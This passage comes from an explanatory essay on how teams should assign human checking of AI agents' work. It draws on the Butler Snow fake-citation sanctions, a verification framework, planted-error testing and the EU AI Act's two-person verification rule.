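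Eleven weeks later, a federal judge in Alabama handled a similar failure in a very different way. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former prisons commissioner against a lawsuit by a prisoner. Two of their motions contained a total of five false citations from ChatGPT. Opposing counsel spotted them. Judge Anna Manasco examined each lawyer's part in the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025):

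| Lawyer | Part in the motions | Own account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the citations | Failed to verify what ChatGPT gave him | Sanctioned |
| William Cranford, drafter | Wrote both drafts, inserted Reeves's additions, signed and filed | Did not usually check citations that supervisors added | Sanctioned |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Did not review the first motion; scanned the second | Relied on Reeves's review | Sanctioned |
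| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email; named on the first motion | Did not draft or review either motion | Released |
| Lynette Potter, attorney | Named on the second motion by mistake | Did not know about either motion | Released |

The errors entered during review, which would normally catch them. Cranford sent his drafts to Reeves, a more senior lawyer, who introduced the errors along with his corrections. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing mistakes but not for legal accuracy. Lunsford said he would not have expected a junior lawyer to check a senior one's citations, because supervisors usually took them from earlier briefs. Skipping that check was reasonable as long as the citations came from those briefs, but when Reeves used ChatGPT instead, his colleagues had no way to tell that the source had changed.

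Lunsford was unusually direct about how an earlier review affected his own. He said he checked the second motion less closely than he would have as the only reviewer, because Reeves had already been through it. He read it mainly for the facts and the headings and replied within about fifteen minutes. Some laboratory experiments found the same pattern when people could see a reliable partner's work, although this is one man's explanation after the event. The format of Reeves's edits may also have made checking harder. According to Cranford, the edits were visibly marked in the first motion but in plain text in the second, so a later reader would have had trouble seeing what was new.

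Formal accountability was already in place. Cranford told the court he understood that signing the motions meant verifying their contents. Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required lawyers to get written permission before using AI for legal research and to check the results fully, and Reeves admitted he knew of the restriction. In practice, a habit of trusting supervisors' citations seems to have mattered more than the signature. The firm's general counsel said afterwards that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even when it comes from someone senior.

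Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*. Manasco did not sanction the firm, which in her view had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". But Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that she also cited the firm's warnings and policies as a reason the lapse called for more than a fine and a reprimand. A policy can therefore protect an organisation even when employees ignore it, and can lead to harsher penalties for those employees.

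Fabricated citations were rare at the firm, which helps explain why nobody looked for them. An outside law firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's filings and found no other fabrications. If each lookup took two minutes, a lawyer checking roughly 2,400 citations to find the five false ones would spend about 16 hours for each one found. All five were among the citations that a supervisor had added, and checking only those would have taken minutes.

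The two orders show shared and individual accountability only as responses to a failure. The lawyers all had a duty to the court when they filed, so the cases can't show which form of penalty would make the next team more careful. Manasco wrote that modest fines and reprimands had proved insufficient as deterrents, but this is a judgement based on similar cases, not a measured effect. Courts also see only the errors that weren't caught before filing. When a colleague looks up a false citation and deletes it in time, there is no hearing and no record of the check.

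## How should checking duties be assigned in a group that uses AI agents?

For each AI contribution, a group should name one person to check it. That person should be able to judge the work and should have the source, enough time and the power to hold the work back. Someone must also check how the parts fit together. Experiments support only some of this advice, and few of them used current AI systems.

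### Six choices and the support for each

| Choice | Recommended rule | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each AI contribution | One named person | Reasoning, plus experiments with older automation in which partners checked more when they expected individual feedback |
| Who checks which claim | Someone who knows the subject and has the source | An experiment with errors modelled on those of language models |
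| What the checker sees | The source before the draft, and no marks from an earlier checker | Experiments with older automation, with mixed results |
| What record remains | The claim, the source page, the checker's name and the finding | Reasoning alone |
| Who may stop the work | Any member, without asking permission | Reasoning alone |
| Who answers for the final result | The project lead for running the process, the whole team for raising doubts | Experiments on groups that worked without automation |

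The evidence for assigning claims to checkers with relevant expertise is indirect. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors they could spot only by knowing the rules for counting emissions, but the experiment did not compare experts with non-experts.

A useful record shows what the checker examined and what they compared it with. The Human-AI Integration Framework (HAIF), a set of working rules for teams of people and AI, warns that "Reading and finding it 'looks good' is not validation" and asks reviewers to write down what they checked, found and accepted. The record should also show whether the checker had already seen someone else's verdict, because otherwise a manager can't tell whether a second check was independent or just repeated the first.

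The case for letting anyone stop the work rests on comparing the time lost to a hold with the time lost to an error. If holding the launch brief takes an hour from each of the five members, and an undetected error loses the team 100 hours, a hold is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the error. People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a case in which bias against an automated weapons system caused harm. A hold should therefore last only until the owner has compared the disputed claim with its source.

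### Four ways to divide the checking

| Arrangement | Work it suits | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named checker | Pooled work, where each section needs one kind of knowledge | One check per contribution | The checker is overloaded, or has a blind spot that nobody else covers |
| Checks divided by expertise | Sequential work that draws on several specialisms | One check per specialism, plus time to allocate the claims | An error lies between two specialisms |
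| Two independent checks | A few claims on which much later work depends, in any structure | Two full checks, plus time to compare them | The second checker sees the first result, or both miss the same thing |
| Collective approval | Reciprocal work that involves trade-offs | Time from every member | Everyone assumes that somebody else opened the source |

Naming a single checker takes the least effort and is the easiest arrangement to run. It also keeps members from each waiting in the hope that a colleague will do the checking. But the result then depends on one person's knowledge, so this arrangement suits the market section better than the whole brief.

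Dividing the checks among specialists is usually better for the whole brief. In the earlier invented example, a specialist takes an hour to check a section and finds 80% of its errors, while an outsider takes two hours and finds 20%. If each of the four sections has a 10% chance of containing an error, four specialists who each check one section spend four hours in total and find an average of 0.32 errors per brief. One outsider who checks all four sections spends eight hours and finds an average of 0.08.

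The division can leave a claim without a checker. For example, the agent might write that customers can cancel free of charge at any time. The lawyer may take this for a pricing decision and the analyst for a legal term, so neither checks it. To prevent that, the lead can put a name beside each factual claim in the draft before the checks start.

Two independent checks catch more errors than one, as experiments with older automation found when people checked one after the other. But the second check adds less than the first. If 100 briefs contain ten market errors and the first analyst finds eight, a second analyst who is equally good and misses errors independently will find 1.6 more on average. The second check takes 100 hours and saves the team 160. If the correlation between the analysts' misses is 0.3, the second analyst finds only about 1.1 more errors and saves 112 hours, barely more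 than the check takes. A company could make better use of the second person's time by having them check only the figures that several sections use.

Group approval is a poor way to find a wrong fact. A one-hour meeting takes five hours of the launch team's time, and perhaps no one there has opened the industry survey. Groups in the COMPAS experiment also accepted wrong predictions more often than individuals did. A meeting is better suited to questions that no single source can answer, such as whether to launch in one country or five. Each member should check the facts in their own section before the meeting.

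### Errors between specialisms, and advice from Hong Kong

A brief can be wrong even when every section is correct. Suppose the analyst's corrected figure of 40,000 customers covers all of Europe, the lawyer has cleared the advertising claims only for Germany, and the engineer has planned servers for a launch in three countries. Each specialist checked their own section against a good source, but none of them had a reason to compare the sections with one another.

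*The New Logic of Teams* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) proposes an integrator role that could help. A commercial lead is responsible for the customer logic, a technical lead for feasibility, and the integrator for the final trade-off. The reason is that people with different knowledge are poor judges of one another's work, and AI makes weak work look polished. A technical colleague may be unable to tell when a commercial specialist has passed on an AI draft with little thought. The paper is a short piece of advice by two University of Hong Kong academics, published with a consulting firm.

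The advice is also to give routine tasks to one person with AI and a clear standard, but to keep a human team with explicit verification for exceptional or high-stakes work.

The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation relies mainly on the Procter & Gamble experiment, in which pairs with AI were much more likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. That result is a reason to keep two specialists on a difficult project, but the experiment did not test the three roles, because it did not assign them or count errors. The lab reports no other test of them.

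An integrator who is responsible for trade-offs between sections may still not check that the sections are consistent. They can settle an argument about price and server capacity, for example, without noticing that the two sides assumed different regions. The integrator also needs a specific checking task. They can list the assumptions that several sections share, such as the number of customers, the region, the price and the launch date, and look up each one in every section. With four assumptions and four sections, that takes 16 lookups. Comparing the sections in pairs would take six readings for four sections and 45 for ten.

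This method finds only disagreements, so it can't replace the specialists' checks.

### What the Human-AI Integration Framework adds

*HAIF* is more detailed. Every AI output has a named human owner, and the team decides in advance how much freedom the AI system has. The decision depends on how well defined the task is, how easily people can verify the result, what an error would cost, and how the system has performed on that kind of task. There are four levels:

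- At tier 1, a person does the work with help from AI.
- At tier 2, AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
- At tier 3, people inspect a sample afterwards. A team without past data starts with 20%.
- At tier 4, AI works within fixed limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

The market section would belong in tier 2. The task is clear and the figures are easy to verify against the survey, but an error would have serious consequences.

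By the framework's estimate, validation at this level takes 30–60% of the time a person would have needed to do the work, and specifying the task takes another 15–30%. A section that used to take 10 hours would therefore need 4.5 to 9 hours of human work, a saving of 1 to 5.5 hours. A manager who counts only the minutes the agent spends writing would expect to save nearly all 10 hours.

A team needs at least five work cycles without a critical error before it goes from tier 2 to tier 3, while any member can lower the tier at once without approval. It is sensible to make raising the tier slower than lowering it, but a run of clean cycles can be weaker evidence than it seems. If a team reviews three market sections per cycle, an agent that makes a critical error in 10% of sections has a 21% chance of making none in the 15 sections reviewed over five cycles. If the reviewers also miss a fifth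 of the critical errors, the chance that they find none rises to 29%, so poor checking can lead a team to check the agent less.

*HAIF* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework in a field study or controlled experiment. Its six-person software team is an invented example, and its percentages are the author's estimates. The framework also assumes that someone hands the AI system a task and receives a finished result. That assumption works well enough when the agent writes a market section, but less well when the analyst and the agent rewrite a paragraph together 40 times.

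### When the agent writes more than people can check

None of these arrangements works if the checker runs out of time. If a group receives 40 contributions a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, it has ten hours of checking to do each day. A checker with four hours a day can check 16, which leaves 24. If those wait in a queue, the backlog after a five-day week will be 120 contributions, which would take 30 hours to clear.

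The group can respond in several ways. The figures below assume that 10% of contributions contain one error each and that a full check finds 80% of errors.

| Response | Errors found per day | Errors released per day |
|---|---|---|
| Check 16 at random and release all 40 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Check 16 and release only those | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Provide ten hours of review and release all 40 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The checker could also spend six minutes on each of the 40. She would find as many errors as she does with 16 full checks if the shorter check catches 32% of them. Six minutes may be enough to catch a misplaced zero but too short to catch most arguments that rest on a misread source. The group can find out by measuring how many errors of each kind the short and full checks catch.

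It is better to choose the 16 by how serious an error in each would be than to choose them at random. For example, the group should check a public price before an internal meeting note. But it should also check a few of the others at random, because people may be wrong about which contributions are risky.

Checking a small random sample helps estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it is a weak way to stop particular errors. If four of the 40 contributions are faulty, a 20% sample (eight contributions) will miss all four 39% of the time.

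A group can address the problem earlier by limiting the incoming volume. It can set the agent to start no new work while 16 contributions await review. This delays work, but the group can see the delay, unlike errors in work that nobody read. *HAIF* similarly recommends that a team without time for validation change its plan rather than skip the validation. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as volume grew, but their data do not show that a limit would have prevented this.

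Protected review time means hours in which the checker has no other duties. The laboratory experiments on sequential checks give some reason to expect a benefit, because loafing by second checkers was clearer when they had other tasks. Reserving hours in a calendar is of little use, though, if colleagues fill them with meetings.

### Labels, feedback and planted errors

Marking the parts that AI wrote takes little effort, but in the eye-tracking experiment on code review, a label alone did not make people check more closely. A label is more useful if it includes the source and page, so the analyst can see that the customer figure comes from the survey and where to check it. Colleagues also learn from a label that an old habit, such as trusting a supervisor's citations at Butler Snow, may no longer be safe.

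The evidence for individual feedback is stronger and comes from the Berlin experiments with older automation. But a company can't give that feedback without knowing which errors a checker missed, and real errors may take months to surface.

A group can test how well a checker finds mistakes by planting errors. Before a check, somebody adds known mistakes to a copy of the AI's draft and keeps a list of them. The checker reviews the copy as usual. Afterwards, the organiser counts how many planted errors the checker found, explains the ones they missed and confirms that none remains in the version for release. *HAIF* recommends this only for teams that already use the framework well, and says they may abandon it first under pressure.

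If the organiser plants 20 errors in an agent's drafts and a checker finds 16, the checker's estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. If she also found 12 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 15, so about three remain. This estimate holds only if real and planted errors are equally hard to find. The organiser can easily change 40,000 to 400,000, but inventing the kind of plausible misreading that an agent produces is harder, so it is better to plant mistakes that the agent made in earlier drafts.

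Checkers should know that the company plants errors, though not where or when. Secret tests could make a colleague's honest mistake look like a trap. Regular tests might also keep people alert, though this is conjecture, since a person who has found nothing for weeks may stop expecting to find anything.

### Could the named checker become a scapegoat?

Naming a checker also creates a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

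A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The system was not AI, but Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of automation bias, because people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

The objection is a good reason to refuse a badly designed role. It is a weaker reason to have no named checker, since blame can still fall on whoever is nearest. What matters is whether the person could have prevented the error. For the analyst, that requires:

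- **Authority.** She can hold the brief until somebody resolves her objection, even if the lead wants to send it, and the director does not penalise her for a reasonable delay.
- **Information.** She has the survey, the instructions that colleagues gave the agent, a list of the parts it wrote and a record of the mistakes it has made before.
- **Time.** She has enough hours for the number of contributions she must check, and the company reduces that number when she does not.

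The owner also needs the skill to judge the work, and may lose it if the agent does all the writing. *HAIF* therefore schedules some tasks for people to do without AI. It also says an owner needs "time, skill, and authority to reject". Yet at the higher tiers, it allows an owner to be accountable for outputs they have never read, after confirming only that the monitoring worked. Such an owner should be accountable for the monitoring. Holding them accountable for every sentence would recreate the problem Elish described.

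The reason for a missed error also matters. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who never consult contrary evidence within easy reach from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. They associate the first with negligence and the second with too much deference. An analyst who never opened the survey may need a reason to check, while one who read 40,000 there and still let the agent's 400,000 stand may need more confidence that the director will back her. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. A manager who gives a checker four hours for 40 contributions has decided that most of them won't be checked properly.

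One practical safeguard is to record any decision to release unchecked work. The analyst lists the 24 contributions she did not check, and anyone who wants to release one puts their name beside it. She is then accountable for the 16 checks she made, and whoever releases an unchecked contribution to save time is accountable for that decision. This proposal is based on reasoning alone, and it fails if managers punish people for keeping the list.

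### The European two-person rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as biometrics. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

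A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from features such as their face or voice without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that compares stadium camera footage with a database after an incident. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count as remote identification, nor does a face check at a stadium gate where visitors step in front of the camera.

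The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers settings where a false match can do the most damage, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

The rule does not apply yet. The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the category that includes remote biometric identification. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, generally exempts systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even without such changes.

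The word "separately" may not secure an independent check, because the rule requires two acts of verification but does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. According to the explanatory passage that accompanies the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their verifications separately. Two colleagues could therefore arguably comply by looking at the same proposed match one after the other, with the first "yes" on the screen. The Commission's guidelines on these requirements could still set a stricter standard.

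Copying could greatly increase the share of false matches that two people both confirm. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% when they judge independently, but 12% when the second copies the first half of the time. Even without copying, the system would influence both people, because both have already seen its suggested match. An organisation could reduce that influence by showing each person several similar faces without marking the system's choice. It could also hide the first person's answer until the second has recorded theirs.

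Adding the word "independently" to the law might not be enough either, since the nurses in Sydney seldom checked independently even though hospital policy required it. Software can keep checks separate more reliably than an instruction can, because it controls what each checker sees on the screen.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), which gives the original wording, requires them to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", but does not explicitly mention time. They must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. An agent that drafts a launch brief would not normally count as high-risk, so the launch team has to settle these matters itself.

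### Duties for the launch brief

The launch team's work is partly sequential and partly reciprocal, and it draws on several kinds of expertise. The team would do best to divide the checks by expertise, add a second independent check for the one number that everybody uses, and discuss the trade-offs in a meeting.

| Duty | Person | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Own and check the market section | Analyst | Writes down the main figures from the survey before opening the draft, then compares the other claims with their sources |
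| Own and check the server plan | Engineer | Tests whether the planned servers can support the number of customers in the survey |
| Own and check the headline and customer quotations | Designer | Finds the original of every quotation |
| Own and check the legal section | Lawyer | Opens every law and ruling that the draft cites |
| Check the customer number a second time | Engineer | Reads the survey page and sends the number to the lead without seeing the draft or the analyst's note |
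| Examine how the parts fit | Project lead | Looks up the customer number, region, price and launch date in every section |
| Hold the brief | Any member | Names the doubtful claim and asks its owner for the source |
| Release the brief | Project lead | Confirms that each check has a record and that no hold remains |
| Provide the conditions | Director | Sets aside the review time, limits the number of briefs and keeps her own estimate to herself until the checks are complete |

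The agent marks each part it wrote and gives the page it used. It can't send the brief to anyone outside the team.

The lead is responsible to the director for releasing the brief and comparing its sections. Each specialist is responsible for their own check. All five share responsibility for passing on doubts, including doubts about each other's sections. The director is responsible for the workload. If she wants the brief before the checks are complete, her name goes beside the unchecked parts.

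If each specialist and the lead spend an hour checking, the checks take about five hours in total. With the earlier numbers, the analyst's hour alone saves the team an expected eight hours. The engineer's extra lookup takes about five minutes and saves the team an expected hour if half of the errors the analyst misses concern the customer number and the lookup catches them.

The analyst should catch the incorrect 400,000 in the draft, because she wrote 40,000 in her notes and has the brief to check against. If she skips this check, the lead can still catch the error by comparing the draft with the engineer's message, which contains 40,000. Comparing the draft's sections with each other would not help, because the agent used 400,000 throughout.

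Afterwards, the analyst records the mistake, and the lead plants a similar one in a copy of a later draft to see whether she finds it. The lead should occasionally plant a different kind of error, such as a correct number from the wrong year's survey. The engineer would probably miss this, because someone who only copies a figure from the page they are given can't tell that it is the wrong page.
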